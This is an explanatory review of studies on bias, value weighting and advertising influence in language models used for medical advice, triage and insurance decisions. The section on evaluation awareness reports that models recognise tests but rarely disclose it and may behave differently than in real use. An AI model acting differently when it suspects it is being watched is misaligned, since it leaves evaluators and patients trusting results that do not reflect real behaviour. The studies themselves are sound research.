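Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found no reliable differences by race or sex in their main comparisons. They tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on cases of patients in pain. Some versions of the cases stated the patient's race and sex, and others gave only a name. Of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study, about 69 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. After they corrected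 for this, none were significant.

Their estimates for pain severity were precise enough to rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale. Their opioid estimates were less precise, and their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. That is nearly twice the 11-point gap in an emergency department study they cite, where clinicians gave an opioid to 45% of women and 56% of men. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Across models, the share of responses giving the same White male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

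Young and Matthews also argue that researchers should measure how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. They cite a study in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs, and in 17.9% when the decision concerned controlled drugs. If changing a patient's race altered 9% of that agent's decisions, it would be hard to attribute the changes to race.

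### Which differences are justified?

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to separate bias from reasonable responses to context. They took 352 records from a children's emergency department, added one phrase to each and asked ten open models to rate the child's urgency from 1 to 5. The prompt told the models to ignore non-clinical details. The table shows how often a phrase changed the rating for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and for a version the researchers trained further on triage cases.

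| Phrase added | Original model: less urgent (%) | More urgent (%) | Trained version: less urgent (%) | More urgent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Stable housing | 18.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6 | 15.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Concerns about safety at home | 1.7 | 33.0 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Having a seizure on arrival | 0.0 | 85.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

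Describing a child as Black changed 19% of the original model's ratings and describing a child as White changed 16%, so most of the effect came from adding any phrase about race. Housing had a clearer effect, because stable housing mostly lowered the urgency rating and homelessness mostly raised it. The seizure row tests whether the models could still respond to medical facts. The trained version could, so it had not become stable by ignoring everything added to the record.

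Larger models were not necessarily more consistent. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers when the researchers repeated the same prompts, but adding a phrase about race or language changed 53% of its ratings. On a separate set of textbook cases, adding such a phrase changed 26%.

Aljohani and colleagues count a change in the urgency score as potential bias only if the added detail gives no clinical reason for it. Race, income and housing should not affect the score when the symptoms are the same. An ambulance crew's advance warning or a recent hospital stay could be evidence of severe illness, and concerns about safety at home might justify seeing a child sooner.

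The same detail can matter for one decision but not another. Homelessness doesn't make a dizzy patient's symptoms more dangerous, but a doctor can't send her home to rest while a relative watches her, so admitting her may be sensible. A model that gave her the same plan it gave a patient with a home would be missing something a good doctor would consider.

Tessler and colleagues' results count against a similar defence of the extra mental health assessments, that mental illness is more common among homeless people. If higher rates of illness explained the models' recommendations, homeless patients should have received more referrals for dizziness as well as for bowel complaints, but they received fewer for dizziness. The two complaints are different problems, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Still, models that respond to homelessness in opposite ways for the two complaints don't seem to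 be applying a consistent medical reason.

### What does a model's explanation show?

Models usually give a reason for their choice, often one that covers both sides. In Basu's pilot, models acknowledged the patient's values every time but changed their advice only modestly. In Hosseini and colleagues' study, models often rated a patient responsible for his kidney failure and then chose by lottery. A critic could say these models list the right considerations without using them.

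However, a careful clinician also names both sides and then chooses one. A doctor may tell a newborn's parents that she understands why they want treatment to continue, and still recommend comfort care. She has considered their wishes but concluded that the child's suffering matters more.

A model's explanation of a single case can't show whether it reasoned about the case or repeated a familiar answer, but its recommendations across a series of altered cases might. If the parents' wishes count, the model should start recommending treatment as the child's outlook improves, and it should do so at a poorer outlook when the parents want treatment than when they don't. If the recommendation changes at the same outlook whatever the parents want, their wishes didn't affect the decision, even if the model mentioned them.

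An explanation can also leave out what produced the decision. Suppose a model recommends a scan for a rich patient but not for a poor one with the same symptoms. Its explanations might be that the rich patient needs a scan to rule out a tumour and that the poor patient is unlikely to have one. Both would sound reasonable, and neither would mention money. A doctor who saw only one of the patients could not tell that wealth had affected the recommendation.

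The quality of a model's written reasoning is only a moderate guide to whether its answer is right, even in diagnosis, where researchers can check the answer. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) scored 1,008 pieces of written reasoning from 17 models. Models with higher reasoning scores tended to diagnose more accurately, with a correlation of 0.56, so the scores accounted for about 31% of the variation in accuracy between models. GPT-OSS-120B scored above average for reasoning (8.90, against a mean of 8.22), but its accuracy of 56.4% was below the median. For value-laden decisions, researchers have no correct diagnosis that would show when a persuasive argument is mistaken.

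### Do models know that they are being tested?

Recent models often suspect that they are being evaluated, and may then behave differently from how they would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

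These figures do not come from clinical cases, so they do not show that models recognise medical vignettes as tests, or that they would give different advice if they did. But many vignettes look like exam questions, and a doctor at work would rarely ask for a yes or no answer to a short dilemma.

The problem could be worst in tests for bias, because a phrase such as "Black, homeless, low income" in an otherwise ordinary case suggests what the researchers are looking for. A model might treat all patients alike in the test but not in a hospital. Young and Matthews found no reliable differences even when only a name indicated the patient's race and sex, which is somewhat reassuring. But they still asked for answers in a fixed format, which could also have suggested a test. A more direct check would be to rewrite real requests from clinicians as vignettes and compare the same model's advice on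 both versions.

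## What would these failures mean for use in care?

A badly weighted answer causes harm only when somebody acts on it. A patient might follow a chatbot's advice, a clinician might accept a model's suggestion, or a hospital or insurer might build a model into the way it sorts patients or approves treatment. Who could notice the error depends on how the answer is used, and in some cases nobody could notice it.

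### A patient asks a chatbot

OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to HIFA's *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). Usually no clinician sees these conversations. Suppose a model tells a woman with chest pain to see her doctor on Monday, because it treats a wasted hospital visit as nearly as bad as a missed heart attack. She is the only person who could object, but she doesn't know the advice depends on this comparison.

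Some errors are also more likely than others to be discovered. If the model sends a patient to hospital unnecessarily, the staff will examine her and send her home, but if it wrongly keeps her at home, no professional will see her until she gets worse. The developer could search its records for similar conversations, but it would seldom learn what happened to the patients.

In survey figures reported by Daily Baltic's *Patients trust AI health advice but expect doctors to take responsibility* (2026), two-thirds of respondents trusted a chatbot's health advice. Trust does not guarantee that people use the advice well, as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted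 website. They each read up to two of ten medical scenarios, chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and listed the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for every scenario. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now outdated.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right level of care, given the full scenario (%) | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
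| Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario (%) | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Named a relevant condition while talking to a participant (%) | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

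Participants often gave the models incomplete information, and they made poor use of the suggestions they got back. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the relevant information, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

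The scenarios had agreed answers, so the study tested medical facts and communication, not values. But in a value-laden decision, the patient has to convey what she cares about as well as her symptoms. Participants who used a model also underestimated the urgency of their cases about as much as those who did not. Making a model more cautious about emergencies might therefore do little to make its users more cautious.

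Testing with simulated patients would not have revealed the problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the model chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and its scores on each scenario only weakly predicted real people's scores. A hospital that tests a chatbot on simulated patients may learn little about what its own patients will do.

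A model can also leave out an option, which is especially hard for a patient to notice. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on mental health questions from clinicians, caregivers and patients. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked specifically about medication, models recommended it in 91% of answers to clinicians and 79% of answers to patients. When the question left the type of treatment open, they recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. Twenty of the models never recommended it to patients who asked the open question, but when asked to rate the drug, those 20 scored it about as highly for patients (+2.2) as for clinicians (+2.0).

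Some of this difference may be justified, since a clinician can prescribe the drug and a patient can't. But a patient deciding whether to see a doctor would want to know that an approved drug exists. If she doesn't know to ask about medication, she may never hear of it, and nothing in the answer will look wrong. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) suggests that clinicians ask patients what they have read online, which could reveal omissions like these, though only for patients who reach a clinician.

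### A clinician accepts a suggestion

OpenEvidence says that about 650,000 US doctors, roughly two-thirds of the total, use its medical chatbot. According to Daily Baltic, the company also says that 60% of searches on its platform relate to clinical decisions. If the company's figures are accurate, a model's priorities could affect many patients who have never used a chatbot.

A doctor is better placed than a patient to catch a factual mistake, such as a dangerous dose, but a value error is harder for the doctor to catch because the recommendation is medically defensible. In a hypothetical case, a model recommends dialysis for an 84-year-old man with failing kidneys. His doctor checks the blood results and the guideline, finds nothing wrong and books the treatment. The man would have preferred fewer months at home to more months with three hospital visits a week. The doctor could have discovered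 the error only by asking him what he wanted, and a confident recommendation makes asking seem less necessary.

Evidence on how far clinicians follow models is mixed. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which language models only marginally improved physicians' diagnoses. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it, which suggests that they often disregarded good advice. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 225 physicians in which expertise alone did not protect doctors from a model set to mislead them.

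Having a doctor approve each recommendation is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Estonian commentator Kristjan Port, in a column summarised by Daily Baltic, points out that it can be unclear whether the doctor would have reached the same conclusion without the model. The patient or her family could provide another check, but they often don't know that a model was involved, and if they hear only the conclusion, they have no reason to ask what the alternative was.

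### An institution builds a model into its decisions

In Yu and colleagues' growth hormone case, GPT-4 recommended treatment when it answered as the doctor, but as the insurer it gave what Harvard Magazine calls a scientifically grounded rationale for refusing. An insurer could therefore get plausible medical reasons for refusals without falsifying anything about the patient.

Insurers already use AI to automate some decisions about whether to authorise care. Harvard Magazine reports that UnitedHealthcare has more than 1,000 AI applications, and that a class action filed in 2023 accused the company of denying claims with a flawed algorithm. Neither fact shows how many of the applications are language models or how many decide claims. Kohane warns that a 3% fall in authorisation rates across a whole system could redirect billions of dollars.

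People reviewing individual cases would not notice a change of that size. Suppose an insurer decides a million requests a year and its approval rate drops from 90% to 87%. It would refuse 30,000 more requests a year, but a reviewer who handles 100 a week would see only three more refusals than usual, each with a reasonable explanation. A patient who is refused would know even less, because she sees only her own decision. Appeals would correct some of the errors, but only for people with the energy and knowledge to appeal.

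The institution has the records that would show the pattern, but it may also profit from the error, which is a good reason for an outsider to check the figures. Once someone finds the problem, the institution can fix it for every later patient at once, for example by resetting a triage threshold using locally reviewed cases. Changing the habits of several hundred doctors would take much longer.

### One weighting for everyone

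Doctors' priorities differ, so a patient with unusual values has some chance of finding a doctor who shares them. If every doctor relied on the same model, that chance could disappear. A search engine shows several sources, whereas an AI summary replaces them with a single answer "stripped of its reasoning and priorities" (BMJ).

In a hypothetical example, 25 doctors each treat 40 patients whose cases resemble one that split Chandak and colleagues' panel 18 to 7. If the doctors split the same way, 720 patients receive the majority's approach and 280 the minority's. A model that always applies the majority's approach would give it to all 1,000. If that approach turns out to be a mistake, the doctors will have harmed 720 patients and the model 1,000. If the minority's approach is the mistake, the doctors will have harmed 280 and the model none. Using a single weighting of values makes every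 patient's care depend on one judgement, though it does not necessarily cause more harm on average.

Uniform advice also makes mistakes harder to discover. When some doctors continue a treatment and others stop it, researchers can compare their patients' outcomes, and the doctors have to defend their choices to one another. Researchers can't make that comparison if every doctor does the same thing. A model's priorities can also change without discussion, as they did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A service that switched from one version to the other would have changed some of its advice for all its patients on the same day.

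The main reply is that patients' care already depends partly on which doctor they happen to see, and nobody has to explain the differences. A model could at least apply the same weighting to everyone, and that weighting could be open to inspection. Researchers can ask it the same question a hundred times, changing only the patient's age or income, a test that no doctor would accept. If the answers show an unfair priority, the public can object.

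That reply is persuasive only if the model is consistent and outsiders can examine it. The models in VALUEPRISM were highly consistent on yes-or-no dilemmas, but that may not hold for other tasks. *User Beware*, a study of drug doses for patients with kidney impairment, found that chatbots often gave different doses for the same prompt. With three runs, up to three pairs of answers could match. OpenEvidence averaged 2.25 matching pairs, ChatGPT 0.5 and Claude 0.25. In addition, nobody outside OpenAI can now examine the version of ChatGPT Health that under-triaged the asthma cases.

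The case for a single weighting also varies by decision. It is good in triage and allocation, but poor in decisions about a patient's own life-sustaining treatment. Two people competing for the same intensive care bed have a strong claim to be judged by the same rule, and so do two callers with the same symptoms. But when beds are available, a patient deciding whether to stay on a ventilator is not competing with anyone. She needs a decision that reflects her own priorities, and applying the same weights to everyone would ignore how the Jehovah's Witness's priorities differ from the surgeon's.

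### Sponsors and brand names

When several drugs are medically acceptable, the choice should depend on what matters to the patient, such as side effects, cost or the number of pills. Advertisers want to influence that choice. Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, reports that in January 2026 OpenAI announced plans to introduce advertising in ChatGPT. Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Advertising and large language models*, warn that advertising in language models may affect patients' choices, and that models already shape which clinicians, tests and treatments patients choose.

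Omar and colleagues tested the effect of drug advertisements in *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians. In the main experiment, the models had to choose one of four drugs. Some prompts began with a real, clearly labelled advertisement for one of the drugs. The advertisement described the product but did not ask the model to recommend it. The patient's details and the four options were the same with and without the advertisement.

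Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that an advertisement for a drug raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. In four combinations of model and case, the share rose from 0% to 100%. For example, two models never chose dapagliflozin for heart failure without the advertisement and always chose it with the advertisement.

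The effect varied by company. According to Jeannot, it exceeded 20 percentage points in all three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models. It was not clearly present in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6. Models are therefore not inevitably susceptible to advertising, though the study does not explain why these three were more resistant.

Checking the answers against clinical guidelines would not have revealed the advertisements' influence, because they mostly shifted the choice between acceptable drugs. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or unsuitable treatments. In a subset of free-text answers, models mentioned the advertisement only 29.9% of the time, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. When models chose the advertised drug, their answers repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared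 with 19.4% in other answers. The models' stated confidence did not change.

Advertisements contain information as well as persuasion, so some of the shift could come from the models learning about the drug. That would still be a problem if only paying companies could supply such information. The experiment placed one advertisement in the prompt and asked one question per conversation. If a company showed advertisements on the screen but kept them out of the text that the model reads, this effect should not occur. Omar and colleagues did not test specialised medical tools or measure whether the answers changed any prescriptions.

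Models also favour particular products when the prompt contains no advertisement. JST's *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a Japanese press release, describes an analysis of about 880,000 recommendations from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Llama 4 and MedGemma. Most active ingredients come in several products, but for each combination of disease and ingredient, one product was the first choice in 97.5% of cases on average. The models tended to prefer original brands to generics, and following their advice could raise drug costs substantially. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) links the preferred products to name recognition and online visibility, and reports that the choices often differed from what doctors prescribe. Past marketing may therefore influence a model through its training text.

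Patients may be more exposed to brand names than clinicians are. In *Curbside Chatbots*, answers that named the antidepressant sertraline included a brand name 17% of the time for clinicians and 35% for patients. A familiar name may help patients recognise the drug, but it could also lead them to ask for the more expensive version.

The user can sometimes remove a sponsor's influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 models on sponsored recommendations outside medicine and found that a user request of about thirty tokens removed the effect in all of them, although this defence did not apply to harmful sponsored products. A patient would also have to know to ask. The better safeguards are those that Omar and colleagues recommend: developers and health systems should keep promotional material separate from clinical advice, disclose any advertising that a model sees, and test models with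 and without it.

### What each remedy fixes and leaves open

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| State the priorities openly | People can see the weighting and object to it | Whether the model follows it, and who had the right to choose it |
| Ask for the patient's values first | The decision can start from her priorities | Whether the answer changes enough, and what to do if she can't speak |
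| Present both sides without a recommendation | The model no longer picks the option | How it frames the options, and whether the patient can use them |
| Consult several models | Disagreement becomes visible | Biases that the models share |
| Label the values in the model | Buyers can compare products before using them | What to measure, and how long the label stays accurate |
| Refer the case to an ethics committee | People discuss the case with those affected | Emergencies, and cases that nobody refers |
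| Bar models from certain decisions | A person has to make the decision | Variation between people, and a model's influence on what they read beforehand |

Stating priorities works best where an institution can express them as a number and test the result, as with the cost ratio in triage. It works less well for an instruction like "respect the patient's autonomy", which two conscientious doctors could apply in opposite ways. For an individual patient, asking about her values is more useful, because a hospital's published priorities may differ from hers. Yu and colleagues note that measuring each person's utilities takes a lot of time, so researchers usually use population averages instead. A model could make these interviews quicker. But the models in Basu's pilot adjusted their advice only modestly, so a service should check that different answers to its questions lead to different recommendations.

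Leaving out the recommendation can amount to abandoning the patient, even though it seems to respect her most. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants had several suggestions and chose among them little better than chance. That result may not carry over to value-laden decisions, because people may be better at judging what they value than which disease fits their symptoms. A reasonable compromise is a conditional recommendation, such as "if staying at home matters more to you than living longer, most people in your position would decline dialysis". The model still gives some advice, but the patient can see the value judgement behind it and correct it.

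Consulting several models helps when they disagree, because disagreement is a sign that the decision may depend on values. The user learns less from agreement, because the models may share a bias. In VALUEPRISM, for example, all 12 models gave autonomy less weight than the physician panel did. Writing about drug brands, Wanjek also warns that agreement among AI systems does not make their advice impartial.

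The "Values In the Model" label comes from the RAISE symposium, a meeting on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. Developers already publish model cards, which Yu and colleagues describe as overviews of a model's training data, intended uses and performance across groups of patients. The label would add information about the priorities behind the model's recommendations.

The difficulty is deciding what to print. VALUEPRISM's percentages would be a poor choice because they overstate how much the models' decisions differ, and they depend on who tagged the cases.

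A label that describes behaviour would be easier to understand and check. It could show how often the model recommended following an informed refusal of life-saving treatment, what cost ratio its triage decisions implied, and how much its advice changed when the patient's wishes did. It would also need to include the date, the model version and whether the model could be exposed to advertising. A hospital that adds its own instructions would have to test the system again, because the developer's label would no longer describe it.

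An ethics committee can bring the patient or family, the doctors and the nurses into one conversation and look for a solution they can all accept, which no label or prompt can do. But a committee that meets days later cannot help a paramedic who has to decide now. Its members also bring their own values, as the four consultants from the United States and Japan showed when they gave different recommendations for the same patient. Referral makes most sense for slow, serious disputes, such as a family divided over tube feeding, and least sense for triage.

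The bluntest remedy is to bar models from making a decision, as some lawmakers have done. A California law in force since 2025 prohibits health insurers from relying on AI alone to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a licensed clinician to decide. The law makes someone answerable for each refusal, but a clinician can comply by reading a model's summary and approving its proposed refusal in a minute, which gives the patient little protection. A ban also can't stop patients or relatives from asking a chatbot at home. The case for a ban is strongest where the institution gains from an error and the patient can't easily reverse it, as with refusals of urgent treatment or the withdrawal of life support.

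### Rules and responsibility

The European Union's AI Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. It also lists systems that prioritize ambulance dispatch, systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, and systems that assess risk and set prices for health insurance. AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, can also count as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Under the Act, the people overseeing a system should be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much and be able to override it.

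A 2026 amendment postponed these protections. The duties for the listed uses, including emergency triage, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A separate rule already requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious. That notice does not explain how the chatbot weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary trip.

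Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its developer intends. Software sold to hospitals for sorting emergency patients is clearly on the list. A general chatbot that someone asks about chest pain may not be, even though it makes much the same decision. The Act's strictest rules may therefore not apply when only the patient could notice an error.

In the United States, the FDA regulates software as a medical device when its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on those recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients. However, a general chatbot may fall outside the FDA's device rules if its maker does not intend it for medical use. These rules also do not govern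 whether an insurer should pay for treatment.

The independent-review condition suits factual advice better than value-laden advice. A doctor can look up the trials a model cites and confirm that dialysis extends life by the stated number of months. The trials do not measure how much those months are worth to her patient, so she could review every source and still miss the value judgement that determined the recommendation.

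The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021), which is nonbinding guidance, holds that people should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. The American Medical Association goes further on liability, holding that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. If an institution requires doctors to use a system in a way that keeps them from reducing those risks, the association's policy would make the institution liable. That is a sensible rule for value errors, because a doctor who never saw the cost ratio in a triage system can hardly be held responsible for it.

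The law is less clear about a doctor who rejects a model's advice. Yu and colleagues note that a patient's values may lead a doctor to override a recommendation, and that legal scholars are still working out the implications for liability. If overriding the model seems legally riskier than following it, doctors will have a reason to follow it even when it conflicts with their patients' values. Port asks how well a doctor must be able to explain a decision to be held responsible for it. For a value-laden decision, the doctor should at least be able to go beyond citing the model's recommendation and say which other option was defensible and why the patient preferred the one they chose.
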